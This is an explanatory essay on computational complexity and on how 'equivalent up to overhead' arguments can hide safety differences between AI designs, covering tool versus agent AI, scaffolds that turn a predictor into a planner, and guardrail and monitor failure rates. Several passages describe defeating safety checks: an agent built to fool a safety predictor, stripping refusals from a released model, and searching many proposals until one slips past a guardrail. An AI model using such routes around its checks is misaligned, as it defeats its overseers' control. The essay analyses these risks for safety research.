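# When asymptotic equivalence hides safety-relevant differences between AI designs

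## What it means for two systems to match up to overhead

Computer scientists often treat two systems as equivalent when each can do what the other does with limited overhead, meaning extra time, memory or other resources. The limit is usually a constant multiple of what the other system uses, or a fixed power of it, and it must hold however large the inputs become. Computational complexity theory, which studies the resources that problems require, relies on such equivalences to reach results that hold for every ordinary computer. Comparisons of AI designs use the same reasoning, but there the overhead can determine whether a system is safe.

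Suppose two programs read the camera of a moving car and output "brake" or "continue", and their outputs agree on every image. The first program takes 50 milliseconds and the second takes 5 seconds. If the car is moving at 30 metres a second towards an obstacle 100 metres ahead, it travels 1.5 metres before the first program outputs "brake" and would travel 150 metres before the second does. The second program's overhead is a constant factor of 100, meaning a multiple that does not grow with the size of the input. But the obstacle sets a threshold, a fixed limit on time, and only the first program meets it.

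### Growth rates

Complexity theory describes how many basic steps a program takes as a function of n, the size of its input. It normally uses the worst case, which is the largest number of steps on any input of that size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard definition of big-O notation: a function g(n) belongs to O(f(n)) if there are a constant c and a starting size n₀ such that g(n) < c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. A program that takes 3n² + 50n + 200 steps is therefore O(n²), because with c = 4 the inequality holds for every n ≥ 54. It fails for smaller inputs. At n = 10, for example, the program takes 1,000 steps and 4n² is 400.

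Big-O is an upper bound, so a program that takes n steps is also O(n²). Theta notation, Θ(f(n)), adds a lower bound, so the number of steps must lie between two constant multiples of f(n) for all large n. The program above that always takes at least 3n² steps is Θ(n²), but so is a program that takes 3,000,000n² steps. At a billion steps a second, the first takes about 3 milliseconds on an input of size 1,000, and the second takes 50 minutes.

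An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is O(nᵏ) for some fixed k, where n is the length of the input. Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking remainders, runs in polynomial time. For numbers of 60 binary digits, it takes at most about 90 remainders. Trial division, which looks for a number's factors by testing every smaller number in turn, does not run in polynomial time. In its simplest form, it can take 2⁶⁰ divisions, or roughly 10¹⁸, on a number of that length. At one division a second, that would take longer than the present age of the universe. Each additional binary digit adds one or two remainders to Euclid's algorithm and doubles the work of trial division.

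### Simulation and reduction

One system simulates another when it reproduces the other's input-output behaviour. The usual proof replaces each basic step of the simulated machine with one or more steps of the simulator, and the overhead follows from this construction. The overhead is sometimes only a constant factor, as Cook and Reckhow (1973) showed in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines* for two idealised computers, one with a fixed program and one that keeps its program in memory.

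The overhead is larger between the random access machine, which can fetch any memory cell in one step, and the Turing machine, whose head moves along a tape one cell at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Turing machine can simulate a random access machine with cubic overhead in time. If the overhead were exactly cubic, with a hidden constant of 1, a thousand steps would become a billion and a million steps would become 10¹⁸. At a billion steps a second, a one-microsecond computation would then take a second, and a one-millisecond computation would take more than thirty years. The cube is an upper bound, so a particular simulation may be much faster, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

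A reduction relates problems instead of machines. *Turing Machines for Dummies* (van Emde Boas, 2012) describes it as an efficient procedure that turns an instance of problem A into one or several instances of problem B, whose solutions then yield the answer to the original. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring because ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. To multiply 7 by 5, a device that can only square, add, subtract and halve computes 144 − 49 − 25 = 70 and halves it to get 35, using three squarings for one product.

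The running time of the transformation also counts. A "reduction" that solved A by brute force and then gave B a trivial question would not meaningfully connect the two problems, so theorists usually require the transformation itself to run in polynomial time. A chain of polynomial transformations is still polynomial, but the exponents multiply. A cubic overhead on top of another cubic overhead is a ninth power, which turns ten steps into a billion. Cryptographers, whose security proofs depend on reductions, measure how little each one loses and call this its tightness.

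### Why theorists ignore constants and polynomials

The number of steps a computation takes depends on what counts as a step. The linear speedup theorem makes this precise for Turing machines with two or more tapes. If such a machine solves a problem in f(n) steps, then for any factor c, another machine can solve it in at most f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps by packing several of the old tape symbols into one symbol of a larger alphabet. With n = 1,000, f(n) = n² and c = 10, a million steps shrink to at most 102,003. The new machine is more elaborate, but the problem is as hard as before, so a classification of problems that kept constant factors would partly reflect the choice of alphabet.

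The exponent in a running time can also depend on the machine. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that a problem's exact complexity may change with the number of tapes or the encoding of the input, but whether it is polynomial or exponential almost never does. He regards this distinction as a middle ground, because the difference between n and 2n steps is too sensitive to modelling choices and the details of technology, while the difference between finite and infinite is too coarse to distinguish finding a solution from checking one.

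Two theses generalise the point. The invariance thesis, which goes back to Slot and van Emde Boas's *On Tape Versus Core* (1984), holds that reasonable machines can simulate one another with polynomial overhead in time and constant-factor overhead in memory. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis, from work that Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds published in 1965, builds on this and holds that a function is feasible to compute if and only if some reasonable machine computes it in polynomial time. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that Cobham thought of relative difficulty as an intrinsic property of a function, like uncomputability. A measure of difficulty that changed with every new machine could not capture such a property.

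The invariance thesis covers only "reasonable" models of computation, which exclude several standard models of parallel computing. In polynomial time, these parallel models can do everything an ordinary machine can do in polynomial memory, which theorists believe is much more than an ordinary machine can do in polynomial time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widespread view that such models misstate the resources physical computing requires. So we can't generally conclude from the invariance thesis that a parallel design and a serial one match.

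"Feasible" in the Cobham–Edmonds sense also doesn't mean practical to run. An algorithm that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰·n steps counts as feasible, though nobody could run it on any input. One that takes 2 to the power 0.000001n steps counts as infeasible, though on an input of size one million the formula gives 2 steps. Aaronson concedes that an asymptotic statement logically need not imply anything about an input of size 10,000. He defends the classification on empirical grounds. He argues that polynomial time has coincided with efficiency in practice so often that theorists grew comfortable equating them, and that whoever rejects the best available theory owes an explanation. That is a good reason to trust the classification when choosing which problems to work on, but it gives much weaker support to a claim about two particular systems, whose constants somebody could measure.

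### The same function, the same program, the same deployed system

Two systems compute the same function if they produce the same output for every input. To run the same program, they must also follow the same instructions. A deployed system also includes the hardware, the available memory, the other work competing for the processor and the deadline for the result. The braking programs described at the start compute the same function but differ in everything else that matters to the driver.

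"The same algorithm" is a looser idea that falls between "the same function" and "the same program text". *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation on programs captures it. One of the paper's examples is Euclid's algorithm in two versions, one that takes remainders and one that repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. Given 1 and 1,000,000, the remainder version finishes after one division, while the subtraction version performs 999,999 subtractions.

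A second example from the same paper concerns a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no values at its branching points. One program follows a single path down the tree, tests six values and outputs the result. Another has a separate rule for each of the 2⁶³ possible combinations and, on its natural reading, inspects all 63 values every time. Both programs have the same states, starting states and transitions, so they are behaviourally equivalent under the definition that Blass and colleagues use. Blass and colleagues accept this result, but reply that if the number of values read is important, the model should include a marker that the program sets whenever it reads one. The two programs then no longer match. Equivalence is always relative to a description, so a fast system and a slow one can be equivalent under a description that leaves out running time.

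Identical program text does not settle the matter either. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that careful optimisation, good use of fast memory and specialised chips can improve performance by several orders of magnitude. Asymptotic analysis leaves out these gains by design. The essay also gives the example of an ant that might come to understand human civilisation if it had galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, though no such ant will ever exist.

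### The giant lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He argues that two systems could be alike in all their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in that processing. As an extreme case, he imagines a machine that stores every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all sound sensible. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and outputs the next line. It would seem an intelligent partner to the person at the keyboard.

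Aaronson asks what resources such a machine would need. He allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for everything two people might exchange before one judged the other to be conscious, and imagines a table that lists every possible history of the conversation with the next reply. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle imitate any human conversationalist within that limit, and anyone who argues that machines can never pass such a test has to appeal to the resources required. These are enormous, because every additional bit of conversation doubles the number of possible histories. Aaronson cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process could involve more than about 10¹²² bits. A table for exchanges of just 406 bits, about fifty characters of plain text, would already have more entries than that.

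Some philosophers conclude that the table is a fiction that should not guide our intuitions. They argue that a compact program with the same behaviour would have to contain representations of concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, because nothing else could explain its compactness. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but declines to rest a theory of consciousness on it. For comparing designs, it is enough to make the more modest point that complexity theory separates the table from the compact program because their sizes differ exponentially. It does not separate two programs of polynomial size in this way, even if one reasons and the other mostly retrieves.

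With a suitable index, the table can supply a reply after little more than a single pass over the conversation so far. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) treats this as trading memory for computation, since with enough storage almost no inference remains to be done. Whether the table is more demanding than a reasoning program therefore depends on which resource one counts and whether one includes the work of filling in the table.

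### What a single cost figure merges

A statement such as "design B costs ten times as much as design A" combines several quantities, even though one can rise while another falls. A system's resource profile lists them separately.

| Resource | What it counts | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | All basic operations, on all processors | The bill for computing time |
| Serial steps | The longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before | The shortest possible finishing time |
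| Memory | Storage in use at once | Which devices can run the system at all |
| Communication | Data that moves between processors, machines or people | How far the work can spread |
| Energy | Power drawn over the whole run | Heat, battery life, running costs |
| Data | Examples or observations the system needs | How many mistakes it makes while learning |
| Advance computation | Work that precedes the arrival of the input | The wait after the input arrives |

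Memory and time are different kinds of resource because a machine can reuse a memory cell but, as Aaronson remarks, not a moment of time. Serial steps in a language model also differ from one another, because part of the chain may pass through text that people can read. Opaque serial depth measures the longest stretch of the chain that does not.

Advance computation is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone is waiting for an answer. *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing* (2025) studies problems in which a program first reads its whole input, in time proportional to the input's length, and then answers each question in constant time. For example, a program can store the running totals of a list of a million numbers, which takes about a million additions, and then find the sum of any stretch of the list with one subtraction. Without the totals, each question might take up to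 a million additions. The saving lasts only while the list stays the same. Changing one entry near the beginning makes nearly every stored total wrong, and a system that relies on answers prepared in advance can then give wrong ones without slowing down.

Two systems can do the same total work but differ greatly in how many steps must run one after another. Suppose each system has to add up a trillion numbers, and every processor performs a billion additions a second. The serial system keeps one running total on one processor. It performs a trillion additions less one, each of which needs the result of the one before, and finishes after 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. The parallel system gives a billion numbers to each of 1,000 processors, then combines the 1,000 partial sums in pairs, which takes ten more rounds. It performs exactly as many additions as the serial system, but finishes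 in about one second if moving the partial sums between processors takes negligible time. Both systems output the same number and use the same 1,000 seconds of processor time, so renting processors by the second would cost the same for either, but only the parallel system would meet a one-minute deadline.

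## The argument that small overhead makes two designs interchangeable

The two braking programs compute the same function, but only one of them stops the car in time. When people treat two AI designs as equivalent, the mistake can be harder to see, because the argument often leaves a premise unstated. In full, for designs A and B, it runs as follows:

1. A can simulate B.
2. The overhead is a constant factor or a polynomial.
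3. Whatever matters for safety survives an overhead of that size.
4. So the choice between A and B does not matter for safety.

Premises 1 and 2 are often theorems, but premise 1 covers simulation in only one direction. A laptop can easily simulate a thermostat, but a thermostat can't simulate a laptop, so the conclusion also requires that B can simulate A. A simulation theorem also covers only what a machine would do with the right program, and a laptop that could run the thermostat's program may be running something else.

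Premise 3 is a claim about what safety depends on, and no theorem about simulation supplies it.

### A race that a factor of two reverses

Suppose an intruder needs 3n steps to copy a database of n records, and a monitor needs 2n steps to scan the access log and cut the connection. Both start at the same moment and run at a million steps a second. With a million records, the monitor cuts the connection after two seconds, one second before the intruder would have finished. If an equivalent design with a twofold overhead replaces the monitor, it needs 4n steps, or four seconds, and the intruder finishes copying one second before the connection is cut. All three step counts are Θ(n). The intruder also succeeds with a larger database, because the new monitor takes a third longer than the intruder at every size.

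If the overhead slows the monitor by a factor s, the monitor finishes before the intruder when 2sn < 3n, or s < 1.5. Slowdowns of 1.4 and 1.6 are both constant factors, but the data is safe at 1.4 and lost at 1.6. The outcome also depends on which programs slow down. If both take twice as long, the monitor needs 4n steps and the intruder needs 6n, so the monitor finishes first.

Premise 3 does hold in some races. If the intruder needed n² steps, the slowed monitor would finish first whenever 2sn < n², or n > 2s. A twofold slowdown would be harmless for any database of more than four records, and a thousandfold slowdown for any of more than 2,000. Polynomial overhead can be harmless too. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the defence takes n, the defence could take n³ steps instead and still finish first for every n from 10 upwards. So anyone relying on premise 3 has to show that the gap between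 the safe and the unsafe outcome grows faster than the overhead, and that the real inputs are large enough for the gap to exceed the overhead.

### Where the argument is valid

The argument is sound when its conclusion concerns what no system can do at any speed. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves such a result about programs that predict whether an AI agent is safe. Let f be any program that reads an agent's code, always halts, and prints 1 for "unsafe" or 0 for "safe". The proof constructs an agent h that runs f on h's own code, then makes a safe request if f prints 1 and an unsafe one if f prints 0. So f is wrong about h on every input. A program a million times faster than f would also fail, because the same construction produces another agent that it gets wrong. All designs for a safety predictor are interchangeable in this respect, whatever the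 overhead between them.

Resource limits matter again when somebody applies the result. The proof lets the agent h take as long as it needs to run f before acting. If f needs a month in a data centre, an agent that must reply within a second can't run it first. The theorem also allows f to be right about every agent that anyone deploys. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* considers restricting f to a small collection of agents, but objects that somebody must then decide which agents f will work for, which is essentially the same problem. That objection is weaker for a company that wants to check one particular agent and knows that the agent's code doesn't contain the checker.

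The argument also works for claims that a system could become dangerous with little effort. Suppose a company releases a model that refuses to help with break-ins, but someone can remove the refusals in an afternoon. For anyone willing to spend the afternoon, the released model is as good as one that never refused. The altered model may run somewhat slower than a purpose-built one, but that doesn't matter as long as the attacker has enough time and money to alter and run it.

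We can therefore show that a system is dangerous by finding one route to misuse that someone is able and willing to take, but to show that it is safe, we have to identify, for every route, a resource that the people who might take it don't have. Suppose a system has 50 possible routes to misuse, and its developers have a 99% chance of having closed each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are closed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one is open to an attacker.

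A design that is one step away from being dangerous can still be safer than one that is already dangerous. A small child is much more likely to set a car moving if the key is in the ignition than if it is in a drawer, even though moving the key takes only one step. If one design causes harm by default and the other only after a deliberate change, the harm from the second depends on how many people make that change.

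### Tools and agents

AI agents act in the world to reach goals. Several proposals would avoid their risks by building AI that only answers questions and leaves the acting to people. Karnofsky (2012) made one such proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would do most for some chosen quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the action to the user, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that even an AI with general abilities could probably run as a tool, and that it would be far safer that way.

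Karnofsky's description already implies the equivalence, because if the two programs share the calculation, somebody can turn the tool into an agent by replacing the line that reports the action with a line that executes it. He considered the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He answered that such people would be deliberately ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the right response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. Under this answer, converting a tool into an agent remains possible, and safety depends on controlling who can do it.

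Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that a planner that only reports would pose many of the same design problems as an agent. It can't examine every possible action, so its proposal depends on which plans its search finds. The proposal is also hard to explain. A chess program's full reason for a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions, and a biologist may have no way to check that a recommended DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Rewarding the program for leaving users with accurate beliefs creates a new problem, because a hopeless forecast can come true by leading a patient to give up treatment. If much of the danger lies in the calculation that tools and agents share, asking a person to approve the result removes less of that danger than Karnofsky expected.

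Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues instead that the two are not equivalent, because tools perform worse. One reason is delay. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can't make the whole process more than twice as fast. The factor by which oversight slows decisions also grows as the program gets faster, so it isn't a constant. Suppose the person and the program each take one second per decision. Oversight then makes each decision take twice as long. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, a decision takes 1.01 seconds with oversight and 0.01 seconds without it, which is 101 times as long. This delay is one form of the alignment tax, the extra time or other resources that a safer system needs.

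The essay's other reason is that agents can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to locate a boundary on a line of length 1 to within 0.001, using points labelled "left" or "right". If the points arrive at random, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it can pick the points itself, it can halve the remaining interval with each one and needs only 10. In such toy problems, choosing the examples reduces the number needed exponentially, from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Premise 2 therefore fails for a tool that must take whatever examples arrive. The gains are often much smaller in practice. For experiments that adapt to their own results, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports constant-factor improvements, which can reach 50% or more over simple designs.

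The essay also includes a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act and only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This is premise 1 again, a claim about what an agent can do, so it doesn't reassure someone who is worried about what the agent will do.

Even if developers start with a tool, its answers may point towards making it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan that uses only its controller's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be uniquely effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. Developers also have commercial reasons to make a tool into an agent without being prompted, since their users want agents, as If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* notes. The claim of danger requires a low-overhead way to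 turn a tool into an agent and people willing to use it, and both exist.

### Turning predictions into plans

The inference from small overhead to interchangeability looks harder to justify for a system that never proposes actions and only estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine outputs the probability of a given answer to a question. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances (ways of acting on the world). Their design keeps the intelligence, leaves out the goals and restricts the affordances to stating probabilities.

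They also concede that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers with other software and feeding the resulting observations back in. The surrounding software, or scaffold, would supply the goal, the means of acting and the memory that the predictor lacks.

This can take only one question per bit of the plan. Suppose a plan is a string of n bits and at least one such plan achieves the goal. The scaffold first sends the predictor the question, "Can some plan that begins with 1 achieve the goal?" It sets the first bit to 1 if the answer is yes and to 0 otherwise. For each later bit, it checks whether a plan that begins with the bits chosen so far, followed by 1, can achieve the goal, and sets the bit by the same rule. If 101 is the only successful three-bit plan, the answers are yes for 1, no for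 11 and yes for 101. Some successful plan always begins with the bits chosen so far, so n correct answers always produce a plan that works. A plan of 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text, takes 1,000 questions, although there are about 10³⁰¹ possible plans of that length.

Whether the scaffold adds only a small overhead depends on which questions the predictor can answer. To determine whether any completion of a half-written plan would succeed, the predictor must already have done most of the planning. If it can only judge finished plans, the scaffold may have to submit an exponential number of them. The predictor could instead predict what a skilled engineer with the same goal would write next. This requires knowledge of engineers rather than a search through plans, and it yields a plan about as good as the engineer's.

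The predictor's accuracy matters as well. If each of the n answers is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and any wrong answer ruins the plan, then the plan succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 bits and an error rate of 1%, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 90% chance of success with the same number of bits, the predictor can make only about one error per 9,500 answers.

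The scaffold also has to ask its questions one at a time, because each includes the answers to the earlier ones. At one second per question, a 1,000-bit plan takes nearly 17 minutes, which is fast enough for planning next week's burglary but too slow for high-speed trading. The scaffold can save time by settling ten bits at once, asking about all 1,024 combinations in parallel. It then finishes in 100 rounds, or 100 seconds. Both arrangements can be described as "one wrapper away", but the faster one asks 102,400 questions instead of 1,000.

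To prevent misuse, the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposes that the Scientist AI also estimate how likely a question or answer is to cause harm, and withhold the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Checking individual questions could catch a user who states a harmful goal. But if the goal is harmless and the plan is harmful, a question about bit 437 of the plan reveals very little of the danger, so the check has to cover the finished plan before anyone executes it.

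### What a guarantee for the predictor covers

Critics doubt that the line between predicting and acting is as sharp as the proposal requires. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expects the system to suffer the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. In the discussion under the online announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter points out that an AI that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once somebody labels its outputs "moves". In a position with 35 legal moves, a wrapper program would request 35 classifications and play the move rated best.

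Another participant answers that agents are a concern because their outputs are selected to bring about particular outcomes. If people plan to respond differently, an agent changes its output to reach the same outcome, while a predictor's output depends only on what is true. This is a good reason to prefer a predictor when developers can leave it unwrapped. It doesn't answer the claim that a predictor is dangerous, and the participant accepts that a scaffold with a feedback loop could easily produce dangerous agency.

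A further comment in that discussion concerns overhead. If competition forces developers to reach a fixed level of ability, and a less agentic design needs more computing to get there, the extra computing might itself create more agency. The commenter knew of no way to work out the net effect without experiments.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that once somebody acts on a predictor's answer, the answer becomes one of the causes of the event it describes. Suppose a predictor announces that a bank has a 5% chance of failing. Depositors stay calm, and 5% is correct. If it had announced 95%, they might have rushed to withdraw their money and made 95% correct instead. Both answers can be accurate, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them. The paper therefore proposes reporting a set of values instead of a single one.

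In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictor could cause serious harm from behind a guardrail only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among those with similar training error, and they prove that the probability of training one is at most C × R. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion, a C of 1,000 would limit the probability to one in a million, but a C of one billion would give a bound of 1, which rules out nothing. The guarantee therefore depends on the size of a factor that asymptotic notation would discard. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small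 because training does not reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

Their guarantee covers the predictor alone and excludes agentic scaffolds, misuse and groups of interacting predictors. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a predictor inside an agent is as safe as the predictor by itself. Their accuracy results also hold in the limit of unlimited data and computing.

Bengio nevertheless hopes to build such an agent. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said developers could ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions on that basis. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled critics' earlier objection that it would be too easy to turn a predictor into an agent this way. Bengio replied that the agent could keep the predictor's safety properties as long as the part choosing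 actions couldn't exploit mistakes in the part checking them. One safeguard is for the predictor to estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions it can't answer reliably.

The risk that a harmful action passes a safety check grows with the number of harmful actions proposed. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a scaffold proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and a deployment layer compares the predicted consequences with safety thresholds. Suppose the check wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 10,000. If the scaffold searches through 10,000 different harmful proposals, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. That is more than 6,000 times the risk from a single harmful proposal, even though the predictor is the same.

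*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a guardrail as capable as the system it guards would probably need similar computing power, which leaves little reason to use the untrusted system. A guardrail also doesn't help if its operator switches it off, and according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Bengio accepts that somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove it.

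### Minds that differ only in speed and memory

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes a broader equivalence argument about AI and people. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that human minds are already universal in a similar sense, because people can come to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, an AI could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people could make up for both by using computers of their own.

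The universality of computers is a theorem, but the universality of human understanding is a philosophical claim, and even if it is true, it relies on time and memory that people may not have. With pencil and paper, a person could in principle carry out every calculation in a language model. If the model needed a trillion operations for each word, and the person did one every second without a break, the first word would take about 31,700 years. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that the understanding gained would be in the notebooks, not in the person who filled them. The essay also parodies the argument in a dialogue between two worms, where one insists that worms can compute anything a creature with more neurons can, and a week later a property developer buys the farm and a steamroller flattens their compost heap.

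The word "only" hides most of what matters for safety. A system running at 1,000 times human speed would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours. A committee that reviewed it weekly would find about 19 years of new work at each meeting.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can achieve by itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it could achieve by first building other systems. A very fast mind, a very large group of minds and a mind of much higher quality could each eventually create the other two, so Bostrom regards their indirect reaches as equal. He includes present-day humanity too, assuming we can eventually build some form of superintelligence. Systems with the same indirect reach can still differ greatly in direct reach. In 1900, for example, the Moon was within humanity's indirect reach even though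 nobody could yet travel there.

If Deutsch is right, people and AIs have the same indirect reach. Whether people can stop an AI that is emptying bank accounts, however, depends on their direct reach at the time. Deutsch's point about adding computers to our own minds is a serious one, because the computers would extend our direct reach too, but people would need to have them before the theft began.

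### Hardness as a limit on AI

Some writers use complexity theory to argue that hard problems will keep AI weak. As *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are very hard in the technical sense, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals and earn only slightly greater rewards, with small long-term consequences. The same then holds for all AIs together. The essay accepts that the argument is valid but disputes its premises.

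The limit on problem size can be real. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a million times more computing raises the largest solvable n by only about 20. But the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and an agent may not need exact answers or have to handle the worst case. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Programs have still solved instances with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

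Complexity classes also apply equally to people and machines, so we can't use them to predict which will do better. The essay quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem in polynomial time to defeat humanity. They would only need better heuristics than ours.

The writer Ramez Naam applies the hardness argument to AI that designs its own successors. He calculates that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure apparently comes from dividing √2, the gain from doubling the effort, by 2. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the AI could get an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. The essay also objects that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power, though a capable agent could acquire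 more.

Small advantages can also accumulate. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen peaked at a rating of about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)), or 94%, in a single game. If we treat that as its chance of winning and ignore draws, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. An operator can also copy a champion-level Go program to another computer, whereas a human champion emerges from millions of children and at least 15 years of training. The essay concludes that limiting what an AI can do by limiting its resources would require tracing how computing and data affect its performance on particular tasks, and how that performance affects economic, military or social outcomes.

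## Constant factors and crossover points in algorithms

A constant factor can be so large that an algorithm is useless on every input anyone will ever have. *Galactic Algorithms* (Lipton, 2010) discusses methods that have excellent asymptotic behaviour but that nobody uses to compute anything. Lipton suggested the concept, and Kenneth Regan named it.

One of Lipton's examples comes from graph theory. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that a polynomial-time test exists for many properties of networks, such as whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, but the general method has huge constants. The computer scientist David Johnson joked that, for any network that fits into the known universe, one would rather wait |V|⁷⁰ steps, where |V| is the number of points in the network, than a constant number of steps set by one of Robertson and Seymour's constants. With one point per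 atom and about 10⁸⁰ atoms, |V|⁷⁰ is about 10⁵⁶⁰⁰, so the joke implies a constant larger than that.

Another example is the sorting network, a fixed pattern of comparisons made in rounds, with all the comparisons in a round happening at once. Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi proved that the number of rounds can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items. An older design by Kenneth Batcher takes k(k + 1)/2 rounds for 2ᵏ items, which is asymptotically worse. For 2³⁰ items, about a billion, Batcher's network takes 465 rounds, so a network that takes c·k rounds, where c is a constant, is faster only if c is below 15.5. If c were 1,000, it would be faster only for more than 2¹⁹⁹⁹ items.

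Large exponents have the same effect as large constants. Lipton (2011) remarks in *Testing Galactic Algorithms* that a method that actually takes n²⁰ steps probably can't be run on any reasonable problem. With n = 10 and a billion steps a second, it would take about 3,200 years.

### Matrix multiplication from n³ to n^2.25

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, each a sum of n products, so the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, or eight for two-by-two matrices. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight were necessary but found a way to use seven.

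Strassen's formulas still work when the entries are themselves matrices, so a program can cut each large matrix into four blocks, multiply the blocks with seven products instead of eight, and compute each of those products the same way. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, or 282 million, instead of 8¹⁰, or 1.07 billion. For n-by-n matrices, it takes about n^2.807 multiplications. Each step also needs 18 additions or subtractions of blocks, compared with four in the ordinary method, which raises the constant factor but doesn't change the exponent.

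The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in O(n^(ω+ε)) operations for every ε > 0. It is at least 2, because the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved an upper bound of 2.376 in 1987. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that improvements since then had been small and extremely difficult to obtain. The best bound was 2.371177 in August 2026. OpenAI then released an AI-generated proof of a bound below 2.258 in September, and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October.

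| Method or bound | Exponent | n to that power, for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| Record in August 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.05 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

The last column leaves out the constants. At this size, a new method with a lower exponent would still be slower if its constant were just four times the old one's.

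OpenAI's October proof established the exponent without constructing an algorithm. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the AI-generated results, the argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Mathematicians reworked the proof within a month. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended the bound from complex numbers to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also showed that the same ingredients can't give an exponent below 9/4. Pass (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

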